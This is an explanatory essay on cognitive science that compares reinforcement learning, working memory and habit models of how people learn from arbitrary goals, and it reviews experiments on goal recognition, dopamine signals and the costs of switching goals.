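Even a small $\eta$ matters when the softmax slope, $\beta$, is 25. If the learner knows nothing about the next image, an $\eta$ of 0.04 raises the chance of repeating the last key from 33% to 58%. A negative $\eta$ makes her switch keys more often than her estimates alone would.

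Stickiness carries over from one image to the next. The model also includes a habit-like process, which is specific to each image. It keeps a second table, $C$, which starts at 0 and rises whenever the learner presses a key for an image, whether or not the press succeeds:

$$C_{\text{new}} = C + \tau (1 - C)$$

Here $\tau$ is a separate learning rate. The two tables then combine, with $\kappa$ as the weight on the habit-like one:

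$$M = (1 - \kappa) W + \kappa C$$

This component helps explain why people repeat mistakes. The learner above had a 6% chance of repeating a failed key. With this component included, if $\tau$ is 0.25 and $\kappa$ is 0.2, her chance is about 25%, because the failed press has strengthened the habit while lowering the estimate.

Finally, softmax turns the combined values into choices, with a share $\epsilon$ of purely random presses:

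$$P(\text{key}) = (1 - \epsilon) \frac{e^{\beta M(\text{key})}}{\sum_i e^{\beta M(i)}} + \frac{\epsilon}{3}$$

Random presses represent slips and moments of inattention when people choose. With $\beta$ fixed, the model has seven parameters to estimate for each person from at most 432 key presses. To check the method, Molinaro and Collins simulated choices with known parameter values, fitted the model to those choices, and recovered the values.

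### How the possible causes differ

In the first section, a volunteer with a learning rate of 0.10 had about a 73% chance of pressing K again after one success. With a rate of 0.25, the chance is about 97%. (Both figures leave out forgetting, stickiness, habit and random presses.)

However, one observation of 73% would not show that she updates slowly. A volunteer with a learning rate of 0.25 would do no better if she forgot about 14% of what she had learned on each trial, pressed a random key on 38% of trials, or valued the goal picture at 0.6 instead of 1. These possibilities lead to different results only as she gains more experience. The table gives the chance of a correct press after one, two and three successes with the same image, assuming it returns every six trials.

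| Successes so far | Slower updating (rate of 0.10) | Weaker reward (0.6) | Forgetting (14% per trial) | Random presses (38%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 2 | 92% | 90% | 81% | 74% |
| 3 | 98% | 96% | 84% | 74% |

A volunteer who sometimes presses at random soon stops improving, because knowing the answer does not prevent these slips, whereas one who is slow to update eventually catches up. Because of this difference, a model comparison can separate trouble with choosing from trouble with updating, even though both lower accuracy. But the first two columns are nearly the same, so slower updating would be hard to tell from a weaker reward in real, noisy data.

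Learning rate and forgetting also interact. Slow updating alone would not leave a lasting gap, yet people whose goal picture changed on every trial were still 11 percentage points less accurate at the end of a block than they were with points. Forgetting can make such a gap last. If a volunteer forgets 6% per trial, repeated successes bring her accuracy above 99% with a learning rate of 0.25, but only to about 91% with a rate of 0.10, because she loses much of what she gains at each encounter before the next one. A lower learning rate can therefore fit both slower improvement and lower final accuracy.

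### Updating fits better than choosing

If the parameters stay the same throughout the experiment, nothing in the model would make it do worse in one kind of block than another. Molinaro and Collins therefore let one parameter at a time differ between conditions. In one version this was the learning rate, in another the share of random presses, in another the stickiness, and so on. The version with separate learning rates did best in both experiments.

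They conclude that the cost falls on updating, not choosing. The evidence that it doesn't fall on choosing is fairly good. If holding a goal only distracted people while they picked a key, a model with extra random presses should have described their behaviour better.

The evidence that updating itself is affected, rather than another step after the feedback appears, is weaker. The model sets $r$ to 1 whenever the goal picture appears, so it assumes perfect recognition. If a volunteer with a learning rate of 0.25 failed to register a tenth of her successes, she would on average learn from success as if her rate were 0.225. In the model's fit, this would look like slower updating, even though the problem was recognition. Molinaro and Collins accordingly make a broader claim in their discussion than in their results section, placing the bottleneck at "the outcome evaluation and integration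 stages".

The newer comparison also did not let the strength of the reward vary. Molinaro and Collins did so in 2023, with mixed results, but in a simpler model without stickiness or a habit-like process. The newer comparison therefore cannot show whether people update more slowly from a goal they value fully or value the goal less.

### How quickly people recognise success

Another measure is how long people take to press the collection key after a good outcome appears. Molinaro and Collins reasoned that people should press it sooner if a simple rule lets them recognise a goal automatically.

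In the experiment with coloured shapes, average collection times fell from 422 milliseconds in the first set of Goals blocks to 316 in the second, which reused the same shapes. Accuracy rose from 53% to 66%. Both changes were larger under the easy rule than under the hard one. The vegetables and other images were new, so participants could not have improved by remembering the right keys from earlier blocks.

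People who were much slower to collect fractals than points also tended to learn much less well from fractals. Molinaro and Collins found this correlation in all six of their experiments. They found a similar one when they compared different kinds of Goals block, such as those with easy and hard rules.

General tiredness or boredom seems unlikely to explain this pattern. Either could have made people slower and less accurate in some blocks, but it should also have slowed their choices, and differences in choice time had little or no correlation with differences in accuracy in the two main experiments.

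This evidence is useful, but choice time is an imperfect comparison because people can press quickly either when they know the answer or when they have given up and are guessing. If boredom made some people hesitate and others press without thinking, the two effects could cancel out in choice times. This is less likely during collection, because someone who pressed D without looking would make errors.

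### Tying the learning rate to collection time

Molinaro and Collins built this relationship into the model. In place of a free learning rate for each condition, they used a single rate, scaled by a weight $\omega$ and multiplied by the logarithm of the person's median collection time in that block. Written out literally, the learning rate in block $b$ is

$$\alpha_b = \alpha \times \omega \times \ln(T_b)$$

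where $T_b$ is the median time. Their revised preprint gives the fitted weights, which averaged −0.94 in the experiment with one to four pairs and −0.62 in the one with coloured shapes. Molinaro and Collins take the negative sign to mean that people learned more slowly when they recognised the outcome more slowly.

When times are measured in seconds, the logarithm of any time under one second is negative, so a negative weight gives a positive learning rate. If someone's median time fell from 0.42 to 0.32 seconds, their learning rate would rise by about a third.

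On this reading, however, the sign is not a finding. A positive weight would make the learning rate negative, and the model would move away from every reward. The formula has the expected relationship built in, and the real test is whether it describes people's choices well. (If the weight entered as an added term instead, its sign would tell us more.)

To compare models, Molinaro and Collins used the Akaike information criterion, or AIC:

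$$\text{AIC} = 2k - 2 \ln L$$

Here $k$ is the number of estimated settings and $L$ is the probability the model assigns to the person's actual choices. Lower scores are better, and each extra setting adds 2 points. The next table shows how many points lower, on average, the model with collection times scored than each alternative.

| Rival model | One to four pairs | Coloured shapes |
|---|---|---|
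| A free learning rate for each condition | 0.9 (not significant) | 6.0 |
| Random presses tied to collection time | 8.2 | 8.5 |
| Learning rate tied to choice time | 5.3 | 7.1 |

The second row is consistent with the earlier comparison, since collection times were more useful for predicting how much people learned from an outcome than for predicting how randomly they chose. The third row suggests that collection time carries information that choice time does not.

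In the experiment with one to four pairs (first row), the rival model had five separate learning rates, one for points and one for each number of pairs. The model with collection times did about as well with only a shared learning rate and a weight, so it gave a more compact description, though not a reliably better one.

With coloured shapes, the model based on collection times clearly beat its rival, probably because it could follow people's improvement between blocks. People learned better and collected faster in the second set of blocks. Median collection time changed from block to block, whereas the rival used the same learning rate for the first and second block of each kind. The result is otherwise surprising, because the rival had separate learning rates for points, the easy rule and the hard rule. It should have been able to match any difference between conditions that collection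 times could produce, and the penalty for its one extra setting was only 2, not 6.

Part of the advantage may therefore reflect general practice rather than a link between recognition and learning. Choice times also varied from block to block, and the model that used them did worse, which counts against practice as the whole explanation. A more direct check would be to fit a model whose learning rate changed between the first and second block of each kind. If it fitted as well as the model with collection times, the timing data would have added little.

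### Does faster recognition improve learning?

Even if collection times do track learning closely, better learning could be speeding up recognition rather than the other way around. Molinaro and Collins point out that someone who has learned the keys will expect to succeed. When she presses K for the carrot, she knows that the goal picture is coming and has her finger ready on D, so she could respond faster without a compressed rule.

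The problem is worse because people mostly collect outcomes after correct presses. A person who learns the carrot on its second appearance contributes about ten more successes to the block's median, most of them fully expected, while someone who learns it on the eighth contributes only a few. Their medians would differ even if both took the same time to recognise an unexpected goal.

Researchers could partly address this with the existing data by looking only at the first success for each image, when the participant is still mostly guessing. If a quick collection then predicted a correct press the next time the image appeared, expectation would be a less likely explanation. But a momentary lapse of attention could still cause both a slow collection and a weak memory, so this analysis would not settle the direction of causation.

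An experiment would have to change recognition without changing anything else, which it could do by training people on the goals before they learn any keys. On the first day, people would sort one set of shapes into goals and nongoals until they could do so quickly. They would see a second set equally often but judge something else about it, such as which shape is larger. On the second day, they would learn new keys with each set as feedback. The rules would be equally difficult, and the sets would be assigned at random. If people learned better from the sorted set, that would show that practice at recognising a goal helps them learn from it.

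In the simpler reverse test, the experimenter tells participants the correct keys for three of the six images before a block starts and leaves them to discover the other three. All six images share the same goal picture, so the goal is equally easy to recognise in both cases, and any difference in collection time must come from knowing the answer. If people collected about 100 milliseconds sooner for the images whose keys they had been told, expectation alone could account for a change as large as the one between the two sets of Goals blocks.

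Neither test would separate the effort of recognising a goal from the burden of holding it in mind until the feedback appears. To separate them, experimenters could show the word "Goal" or "Nongoal" again with the feedback on a random half of trials. Participants could not predict when the label would return, so they would have to remember the goal on every trial, but on labelled trials they could read the result. If they learned more from labelled feedback, recognising the goal would be part of what hinders learning. If they learned equally little from both kinds of feedback, the difficulty would more likely come from holding the goal in mind.

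### What a learning rate can hide

A person can also have a low fitted learning rate without slowly updating any value. A volunteer might keep no value estimates and, after a success with the carrot, either remember "K for the carrot" until the carrot returns or forget it and guess. If she remembers 96% of the time, she will press K on about 97% of her next chances, like the learner with a rate of 0.25. If a demanding goal reduces her recall to 59%, she will press K about 73% of the time, like the learner with a rate of 0.10.

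The cost in this example is entirely in memory for the keys, but it could appear in the model as a problem with updating. Molinaro and Collins expect the part of their model labelled reinforcement learning to include contributions from working memory, and they do not claim that it corresponds to a particular process in the brain. They also treat the forgetting term as a proxy for a mixture of working memory and reinforcement learning that their data could not separate.

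The design is partly responsible, because every block in these experiments had six images, so the number of associations people had to remember never changed. Working memory has a capacity limit and the delta rule does not, so varying the number of images per block can help show which of the two a new goal disrupts.

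## Whether people are learning values in these tasks

Researchers have already varied the number of images per block in experiments with ordinary feedback. In *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, Collins (2025) brought together seven such datasets from 594 people, who had learned by trial and error which of three keys went with each image. In six of the datasets the feedback was always truthful, and a block contained between two and six images. Collins concluded that people learned through working memory and a habit-like process. She found no evidence of the slow value learning that the delta rule describes.

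If she is right, the volunteer in the carrot task could learn to press K without estimating how rewarding K will be. The volunteer would still know from the goal picture that she had succeeded, but no value would build up from it.

### Two processes that share the choices

People learn two or three associations almost at once and six associations gradually. Earlier models accounted for this by combining fast, limited working memory with slow, unlimited reinforcement learning. Collins kept the working memory component and looked for a better version of the reinforcement learning component.

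The working memory module keeps a table, $W$, with an entry for each pairing of an image with a key. All entries start at 1/3. One success is enough to store the answer, while a failure lowers the entry by a share $b$:

$$W_{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{after a success} \\ (1 - b)\,W & \text{after a failure} \end{cases}$$

A single failure rules out a key completely if $b$ is 1 and has no effect if $b$ is 0. On each trial, every entry the learner has not just updated moves back towards 1/3 at rate $\phi$, using the forgetting formula from the previous section.

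In the older models, the slow module uses the delta rule, with $r$ as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Collins replaces this with the habit-like process from the previous section, in which every press strengthens a key, right or wrong. Here its table, $H$, starts at 1/3:

$$H_{\text{new}} = H + \alpha (1 - H)$$

Softmax turns each table into probabilities, and the model then takes a weighted average of the two:

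$$P(\text{key}) = w\,P_{W}(\text{key}) + (1 - w)\,P_{H}(\text{key}), \qquad w = \rho \times \min\left(1, \frac{m}{n}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of images in the block, $m$ is the number that working memory can hold, and $\rho$ is the person's overall reliance on working memory. Someone with a capacity of 3 and a $\rho$ of 0.9 would give working memory a weight of 0.9 in a block of two images but only 0.45 in a block of six. (The full model also includes random presses and stickiness, as in the previous section.)

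### How a habit can come to favour the right key

On its own, the habit-like module learns very poorly. It strengthens whichever key the volunteer happens to press first, making her more likely to press it again, and her first choice is wrong two times out of three.

Working memory changes which keys she presses. Suppose she has seen the carrot ten times and has remembered enough to press K six times and J and L twice each. With an $\alpha$ of 0.03, the habit strength is about 0.445 for K and 0.373 for each of the others. If $\beta$ is 25, softmax gives K a probability of 75% from habit alone. This calculation uses only how often she pressed each key. Successes matter because they led her to press K more often.

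When she has forgotten what happened last time, the habit will still make her tend to press K, and each press strengthens it further. She ends up with a lasting tendency to choose correctly, although the process that maintains it works the same way whether she succeeds or fails.

Collins confirmed this with simulated learners that chose between two options 50 times. Their working memory was crude and held only the last result from each option. Without help from memory, the habit stayed at chance, however often the better option gave a reward. When memory had half of the weight, the habit came to favour the better option, and more strongly the more often that option was rewarded. This looked much like reinforcement learning, so researchers could easily mistake one process for the other in a task with two options.

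### The mistakes people repeat

Having three keys makes it easier to tell the processes apart, because each image has two wrong keys. For each mistake, Collins counted how often the person had already pressed that wrong key for that image and how often they had pressed the other one. People who learn from failure should avoid the key that has failed more often, so when they make a mistake, they should usually press the wrong key they have pressed less.

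That was true overall in all six datasets with truthful feedback, and the difference was large when there were few images but shrank as the number of images grew. In four of the five datasets that had blocks of six images, people in those blocks no longer seemed to avoid their earlier mistakes. In two datasets, one from children and young adults and one that included people with schizophrenia, the pattern reversed late in learning, so that people's mistakes with many images tended to be ones they had made before.

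An example shows why this is hard to explain with reinforcement learning. Suppose the volunteer has pressed J for the carrot twice, failed both times, and never tried L. There are six images, so working memory has a weight of 0.45 and fades by 10% per trial. The slow process has a learning rate of 0.03, and failures count fully ($b = 1$). The table gives her chances of pressing each wrong key the next time she sees the carrot.

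| Slow process | Presses J again | Tries L |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 13% | 43% |
| Reinforcement learning that ignores failures | 18% | 41% |
| Habit | 32% | 34% |

The middle row is the most important. Collins tried a version of reinforcement learning that learns only from successes, but it can't explain why people stop avoiding J with six images. Working memory still contributes to those choices and steers people away from J, so the slow process has to push them towards it, as a habit does. After a third failure with J, the habit model gives her a 38% chance of pressing J and a 31% chance of pressing L. With only two images, working memory has most of the weight, so the same model gives her a 6% chance of pressing J after two failures, against 47% for L.

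Collins also tested several other explanations. Pressing keys more randomly could hide the avoidance of past mistakes, but would make people much less accurate than they were. A general preference for one key could also lead to repeated mistakes, but adding such preferences to the RL model didn't reproduce the pattern. Neither did letting the RL values fade or removing working memory's influence whenever there were more images than it could hold.

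The habit in the best-fitting model still depends partly on outcomes. The same $b$ applies to both modules, so a failure strengthens the habit less than a success does. If $b$ were 0, the habit would grow only after successes and would be identical to reinforcement learning that ignores failures. The case for a habit therefore depends on failures strengthening it. Another version of the model used equal learning rates for successes and failures and estimated what number the slow module received after a failure, where 0 would mean standard reinforcement learning and 1 a pure habit. The estimate was high for most people, which gives some support to the case for a habit.

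Collins also fitted a model that combined working memory, habit and reinforcement learning. It did not fit better than the model with only working memory and habit, but it could still reproduce the pattern of errors. The data therefore show that people could have learned these associations without reinforcement learning, but do not rule out that some reinforcement learning took place.

### A wider search for value learning

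Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, question the delta rule using a very different task. Their 862 participants chose repeatedly among four options that each gave between 1 and 100 points. Each option's average reward drifted over a block of 150 choices, and individual rewards varied around that average. Because the best option could change, a running estimate of each option's value should have been useful.

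The researchers tested how well each model predicted the choices of people whose data they had not used to fit it. The best traditional RL model predicted 60.6% of choices, compared with 25% for guessing. A neural network with no preset rule for using a person's past choices and rewards predicted 68.3%. This meant the RL model was missing something systematic, and the researchers looked for it by replacing one part of the model at a time with a small neural network.

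| Model | Choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Best traditional RL model | 60.6% |
| Same structure, but any formula for updating values | 60.8% |
| Updates can also depend on the values of the other options | 65.4% |
| Updates depend on a separate memory of past rewards and actions | 68.3% |
| Unrestricted neural network | 68.3% |

The second row shows that changing the formula does not help. The network could learn any rule for combining an option's old value with the latest reward, and it learned one close to the delta rule. The limitation was the structure, which has to summarise everything a person knows about an option in one number.

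The model that matched the unrestricted network instead calculates the value of the chosen option from the latest reward and the state of a separate memory. It doesn't use the option's previous value, so it has no prediction error. In this model, how much a reward of 60 points encourages someone to choose the same option again depends on what other rewards they have received and how far they are through the block.

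People's choices show one reason why the delta rule falls short. Suppose one option gives 40 and then 60 points, and another gives 80 and then 60. With a starting value of 50 and a learning rate of 0.3, the delta rule ends at about 51 for the first and 59 for the second, so a person should be more likely to stay with the second. But Eckstein and colleagues found that people were more likely to stay with an option whose rewards had just risen, like the first, as if they expected the rise to continue.

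These results are consistent with people still accumulating information from rewards. Parts of the model's memory changed a little after every reward, nearly as they would under the delta rule, but they tracked rewards in general and not the value of a particular option. The researchers also fitted one model to everybody, so the more flexible networks might have gained some of their advantage by picking up what kind of person was choosing, although further analyses suggested that this was not the main reason.

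The study also gives only partial support to Collins's alternative. The best model had one module for past rewards and another for past actions, so repetition affected choices, but people also kept responding to how large their rewards were. Collins separated processes by their capacity, which this experiment could not do because there were always four options. In both studies, the usual running estimates of value describe people poorly, but the results support different replacements.

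### The case for reinforcement learning

A model combining working memory with a habit again fitted best in the seventh dataset, where feedback was not always truthful. In that experiment, 34 people learned three or six associations at a time, and the right key led to positive feedback only 92% or 77% of the time. This result addresses the concern that Collins's task might give people no reason to use reinforcement learning because its feedback is always truthful.

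But the "working memory" in this version looks a lot like reinforcement learning. Its learning rate was free to vary, so it could average over several outcomes using the delta rule. Collins distinguished it from the slow module by making it forget and by requiring it to have more influence with three images than with six. One could just as well call it reinforcement learning with a limited capacity. She mentions a similar possibility, that the brain's reward system does learn values but only within the limits of working memory. Her results are mainly evidence against a slow, unlimited store of values, and the dispute is partly about what the term "reinforcement learning" should cover.

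Response times give more direct support for a slow learning process. *Modeling decision dynamics disentangles working memory, cognitive control and reinforcement learning* (Bera, Fengler and colleagues, 2026) modelled people's choices and response times together. Its main analyses covered 87 healthy people and 67 people with schizophrenia, who learned two to five associations per block. In the healthy group, the estimated RL learning rate was only 0.0073, lower than the estimate from choices alone. Even at that rate, with a $\beta$ of 25, ten successes would raise the chance of pressing the right key from 33% to about 62%. When the researchers set the rate to 0, their simulations no longer matched people's accuracy, and the simulated responses were too slow.

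This shows that the model needs some slow process, but not that the process learns values. Setting the rate to 0 removes the slow module without testing a habit in its place. A habit would also strengthen the tendency to press the right key a little with each correct press, and could speed up responses just as gradually. *Neural decision dynamics underlying reinforcement learning and working memory* likewise treats gradual gains in accuracy and speed as signs of reinforcement learning, but a habit could produce those gains too.

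A later test in Bera and colleagues' experiment is harder to explain with a habit. After all the learning blocks, participants saw pairs of images and had to pick the one that had brought them more reward. The images came from different blocks, and too much had happened since then for working memory to help much. The model was fitted without these choices, yet its learned values predicted how often people would pick the more rewarded image to within about 2 percentage points on average. The version fitted to choices alone overestimated this rate by about 5 points.

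The volunteer could not tell from a habit of pressing K for the carrot whether the carrot had brought more successes than the cartoon character in an earlier block. Nor could she tell from the total number of presses, since she saw each image ten times and pressed a key nearly every time. She might have noticed that some images felt easier than others, or remembered particular successes, but the simplest explanation is that she had learned something about how rewarding each image was.

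This doesn't necessarily contradict Collins, who acknowledges that delayed tests like this one fit standard accounts of reinforcement learning. For this test, Bera and colleagues calculated a value for each image, regardless of which key the person had pressed. People could learn how well things usually went with the carrot image and still rely on memory and habit to choose a key for it. They would then be learning values without using them to make the decisions that researchers usually explain with values.

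The other main argument for reinforcement learning is that dopamine cells respond to reward prediction errors. In *Striatal dopamine can enhance both fast working memory, and slow reinforcement learning*, Westbrook, van den Bosch and colleagues (2025) studied 100 people who learned two to five associations at a time. They measured how quickly each person's striatum produced dopamine. Participants did the task after taking a placebo, methylphenidate (which increases dopamine signalling) or sulpiride (which blocks one type of dopamine receptor).

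People who produced dopamine faster relied more on working memory, and sulpiride reduced that reliance. Methylphenidate made people more accurate and increased the benefit they got from each earlier correct response. In the researchers' model, which contained only working memory and reinforcement learning (RL), methylphenidate also raised the RL learning rate among people with high dopamine production, but this effect was not statistically significant after correction for the number of parameters tested. Because the model had no separate habit process, faster habit growth could also have looked like a higher RL learning rate. The study is good evidence that dopamine affects learning through working memory, but weaker evidence that it affects slow value learning.

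Some dopamine signals resemble the habit rule. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained mice to go left or right depending on a sound. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum rose when the mice moved to one side. This response shrank as they learned to make that movement after a particular sound, and grew again when an unfamiliar sound came before the movement. The response did not depend on the size of the reward. The researchers interpret it as the difference between the action the mouse takes and how predictable that action was, which is what $1 - H$ measures in Collins's model. Stimulating dopamine release there as the mice chose made them more likely to repeat the same choice after the same sound.

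However, Greenstreet and colleagues also found reward prediction errors in another part of the mice's striatum. They concluded that the action signal could not support learning from reward by itself, and needed another process to guide the animal towards the right choice. In the mice that process seems to have been reinforcement learning, while Collins attributes the same role in people to working memory. The experiment makes a habit-like process more plausible, but it doesn't suggest that brains make no use of learned values.

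Even a real prediction error in dopamine might have nothing to do with value. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) recorded dopamine in rats that were learning which neutral cue would follow another. Dopamine tracked errors in these predictions as well as errors in predicting reward. So the reward-like brain signals that McDougle and colleagues found after goal pictures could partly reflect how unexpected a picture was, not only how good it was.

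### When zero points are the goal

None of these studies asked people to adopt an unusual goal, but Pan and colleagues made "+0" the goal in half of the blocks in their experiment. Each block had either two or six images, so the researchers could also estimate how much people relied on working memory. Each image appeared 13 times. Of the 118 people who finished, about half were students and the rest came from a recruitment website. The analysis covered 90 of the 118.

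| | Correct with "+1" as goal | Correct with "+0" as goal | Extra mistakes per image with "+0" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two images | 90% | 83% | 0.9 |
| Six images | 75% | 71% | 0.5 |

Both differences were statistically significant. The gap between the two goals narrowed as a block went on. After ten appearances of each image, people seeking "+0" were right 94% of the time with two images and 85% with six.

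Pan and colleagues compared a model that combined working memory with a habit to two models that combined working memory with different versions of reinforcement learning. The habit model did best for both goals, with an estimated probability of 0.99 that it described more people than either of the others. When people had six images to learn, they tended to repeat earlier mistakes in a way that the reinforcement learning models could not reproduce. These results agree with Collins's and extend them to a goal that people had only just adopted.

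In the habit model, people relied less on working memory with "+0", whether there were two images or six. The habit's learning rate and the rate of forgetting were about the same for both goals. Pan and colleagues suggest that people need mental control to keep treating "+0" as a success, and that this leaves less control for remembering the keys.

This explanation is plausible, but the goal does not seem to take up a fixed amount of storage. Suppose that holding the goal reduced someone's capacity from three associations to two. In Collins's formula, a person with a $\rho$ of 0.9 would still give working memory a weight of 0.9 with two images, since both would still fit. With six images, the weight would fall from 0.45 to 0.30. The cost should therefore appear only in the longer blocks. But the unusual goal added more mistakes with two images than with six, and the drop in reliance on working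 memory was also statistically clearer with two. The difference between the two costs was not significant, however. An unusual goal may disrupt working memory more generally, perhaps by drawing attention away from the keys when feedback appears.

People might also have misread the feedback. They were worse at recognising the goal when it was "+0" than when it was "+1", though with six images the difference was only at the edge of significance. Pan and colleagues consider this a minor cause, because people recognised goals better with six images than with two but chose keys less accurately. That comparison shows that recognition doesn't explain why six images are harder to learn. It is weaker evidence about why "+0" is harder than "+1", because for that difference recognition and key choice followed the same pattern, with stronger evidence of an effect on both when there were two images.

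A rough calculation suggests that misreading outcomes partly explains why people choose more wrong keys when the goal is "+0" than when it is "+1". The researchers' estimates of d-prime at the start of a block with two images are about 3.4 for "+1" and 2.9 for "+0". If misses and false alarms were equally common, people would misread about 4.6% of outcomes when the goal was "+1" and 7.1% when it was "+0". Over 13 appearances, that is an extra 0.3 misreadings per image, compared with 0.9 extra wrong key choices. One misreading can lead to more than one wrong choice, because someone who mistakes "+1" for a success when the goal is "+0" will want to press the same wrong key again. Pan and colleagues also excluded people who misread more than 20% of outcomes when the goal was "+1" but allowed up to 35% when it was "+0", so some people who often misread "+0" probably remained in the analysis.

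Misreading feedback could also look like reduced reliance on working memory in the model. The model's working memory uses feedback to identify the right key, and the model assumes that people always read the feedback correctly. If the volunteer mistook a success for a failure, the model's working memory would store the key as right while she remembered it as wrong. The model would then predict her choices less well, and giving working memory less weight could improve the fit without changing the fading rate or the habit's learning rate. Pan and colleagues' results are therefore consistent with less use of working memory, wrong information entering it, or both. A model that used each person's collection presses as a sign of how they had read the feedback might help to separate these explanations.

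One of Collins's datasets suggests that people can easily treat zero as a success in some settings. In half of the blocks, 30 people tried to avoid losing points. The right key brought "0" and the wrong keys brought "−1". They learned as well in these blocks as in blocks where the right key brought "+1" and the wrong keys "0". The sample was small, but the result suggests that Pan and colleagues' task was difficult because of the conflict it created. People had to accept a zero when they could have had a point, and treat the point as a failure.

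### What "assigning value" may amount to

If working memory and habit are enough, people may use a goal in learning only to decide whether they have succeeded. When the fractal appears, the volunteer compares it with the goal, and her decision is the $r$ in the formula for working memory. It determines whether she stores K as the right key for the carrot. From then on, she presses K because she remembers the answer or because she has pressed it so often. Neither the memory nor the habit has to contain an estimate of how good the result of pressing K will be.

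On this view, the volunteer still needs a reward function to sort the pictures into successes and failures, and a simple rule for the goal would still help her do this. But "assigning value" to the picture would mean only that she treats it as a success in the task, not that it has become valuable in the way money is or that value has passed from it to the key.

A habit would also make a difficult goal impair performance for longer. While the volunteer struggles to remember which picture she wants, she presses more wrong keys, and each wrong press makes that key slightly more habitual. Later, when she recognises the goal easily, she may still have to overcome habits formed by mistakes at the start of the block. With the delta rule, any failure she recognised would instead make the wrong key less attractive.

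The evidence for this view comes from ordinary feedback and from "+0", not from new pictures. Molinaro and Collins's fractal experiments could not separate reinforcement learning from working memory.

A delayed test like the one in Bera and colleagues' experiment could help to settle the question. Participants would learn which keys to press for many images, with either points or fractals as feedback. Correct presses would lead to the goal 90% of the time for some images and only 60% for others. Later, without seeing the fractals again, participants would choose which image of each pair had brought them more success. If they could do this only for images they had learned with points, then goal fractals would seem to guide memory without creating lasting values. If they did equally well with both kinds of feedback, they must have learned something about value from the fractals, even if they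 had used memory and habit to choose the keys.

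## The cost of changing goals and the tendency to keep them

People need a new goal when the task changes, whether a goal gives an outcome lasting value or only lets them recognize when they have succeeded. Changing goals can be demanding because they have to hold the new goal in mind and may also have to work differently, for example by attending to other features or answering more cautiously.

Most of the experiments so far combined these costs. When the fractals changed on every trial, the volunteer had to remember a new goal picture and stop looking for the old one. Pan and colleagues came closer to isolating the cost of holding a goal, because "+0" stayed the goal for a whole block and still slowed learning. To isolate the cost of changing goals, researchers need goals that are easy to remember but require people to work in different ways.

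### Switch costs

Psychologists usually study such changes by having people alternate between two simple tasks. In an example from *An Episodic Model of Task Switching Effects*, people judge whether a digit is odd or even if a cue is blue or red, and whether it is larger or smaller than five if the cue is yellow or green. People do worse when the task changes from the previous trial than when it repeats, and this difference in performance is called the *switch cost*. If someone took 700 milliseconds to answer when the task repeated and 850 when it changed, their switch cost would be 150 milliseconds. Researchers compare error rates in the same way.

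*Well under control* lists three explanations, which could all be partly right. People may need time to set up the new rules, the old rules may stay active for a while, or seeing the digit may bring back what they did with it under the other rule. The last explanation resembles the interference that Molinaro and Collins found when they swapped the labels on their fractals.

### Control settings that move gradually

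People can also change goals within a single task. *The Cost of Adjusting Cognitive Control* (Grahek, Leng and colleagues, 2023) used the Stroop task, in which people name a word's ink colour and ignore its meaning. This is hard when the word "red" appears in green. Participants completed as many words as they could in each short interval. Before every interval, a cue told them to be as accurate or as fast as possible. The goal stayed the same throughout some blocks and changed often in others.

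The researchers used a choice model like Frömer and colleagues' to describe people's performance. The *drift rate*, $v$, is how quickly evidence for an answer builds up, and the *threshold*, $a$, is how much evidence a person needs before answering. In the first experiment, with 50 people, thresholds were 0.14 higher on average when the goal was accuracy than when it was speed. This difference was 0.07 smaller in blocks where the goal kept changing. People therefore adjusted their caution less when they had to adjust it often, although neither goal was hard to remember. Changing goals had no such effect on drift rates.

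Grahek and colleagues explain this by assuming that control settings take time to move:

$$da = -\tau\,(a - a^*)\,dt + \text{noise}$$

Here $a^*$ is the best threshold for the current goal, and $\tau$ sets how quickly the actual threshold approaches it. The drift rate follows the same rule. With the simulations' parameter values and no noise, the threshold covers 53% of the distance to $a^*$ in 250 time steps and 89% in 750. If the task starts before the threshold reaches $a^*$, the person begins with a threshold between the best ones for the old and new goals. As this predicts, thresholds fell short by less when people had 750 milliseconds between the cue and the task than when they had 250.

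The model also includes a reason to aim for a smaller change in the first place. People choose the settings that maximise

$$\frac{w_1(1 - ER) - w_2\,ER}{DT + t} - v^2 - e^{\,C_v(v - v_0)^2 + C_a(a - a_0)^2}$$

The fraction is the reward for correct answers minus the penalty for errors, divided by the time per answer. $ER$ is the error rate, $DT$ is the decision time and $t$ is the time for everything else, such as pressing the key. The $v^2$ term is the effort of processing quickly. The last term grows as the new settings get further from the current ones, $v_0$ and $a_0$. If $C_a$ is 1, changing the threshold by 0.2 adds about 0.04 to the cost, and changing it by 0.4 adds about 0.17.

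In a second experiment, 55 people knew in advance whether the goal would stay fixed or change every eight, four or two intervals. The more often they expected it to change, the less they adjusted their thresholds between goals. Drift rates showed the same pattern, but less clearly.

*Control Adjustment Costs Limit Goal Flexibility*, a later paper by the same group (Grahek, Leng and colleagues), reports four experiments of this kind. In one of them, people took about 128 milliseconds longer per answer when aiming for accuracy than when aiming for speed, and changing goals reduced this difference by about 28 milliseconds. Only about 11 of those milliseconds appeared when the researchers compared intervals just after a change with intervals that repeated the goal, and even that effect was uncertain. So people seem to have adjusted less fully to each goal throughout the blocks where the goal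 could change, as they would if they expected to change again soon. The evidence that extra time helps is weaker, because extra time reduced the shortfall in estimated thresholds but had an unclear effect on response times.

### Keeping a goal after a better one appears

In these experiments a cue told people when to change goals. When people decide for themselves, they often keep a goal for too long.

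In *Intention beyond desire*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023) asked 50 students to steer a hungry figure across a grid to either of two equally distant restaurants in as few steps as possible. The instructions warned that random drifts might push the figure off course. On the last trial, as soon as a student moved towards one restaurant and away from the other, the program deliberately pushed the figure one square the opposite way, which left it nearer to the restaurant the student had not chosen.

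The best policy was then to change restaurants, but 35 of the 50 students (70%) kept going to the original one. A model that planned for the highest expected reward never kept going to the original restaurant in 50 runs. Cheng and colleagues conclude that people form an intention, which commits them to one future and keeps them from reconsidering the alternatives.

This mistake added only two steps to a journey of about ten, because the push put the figure one square further from the first restaurant and one square nearer to the second. Some students may have pressed the same key again to undo the push, without comparing the distances.

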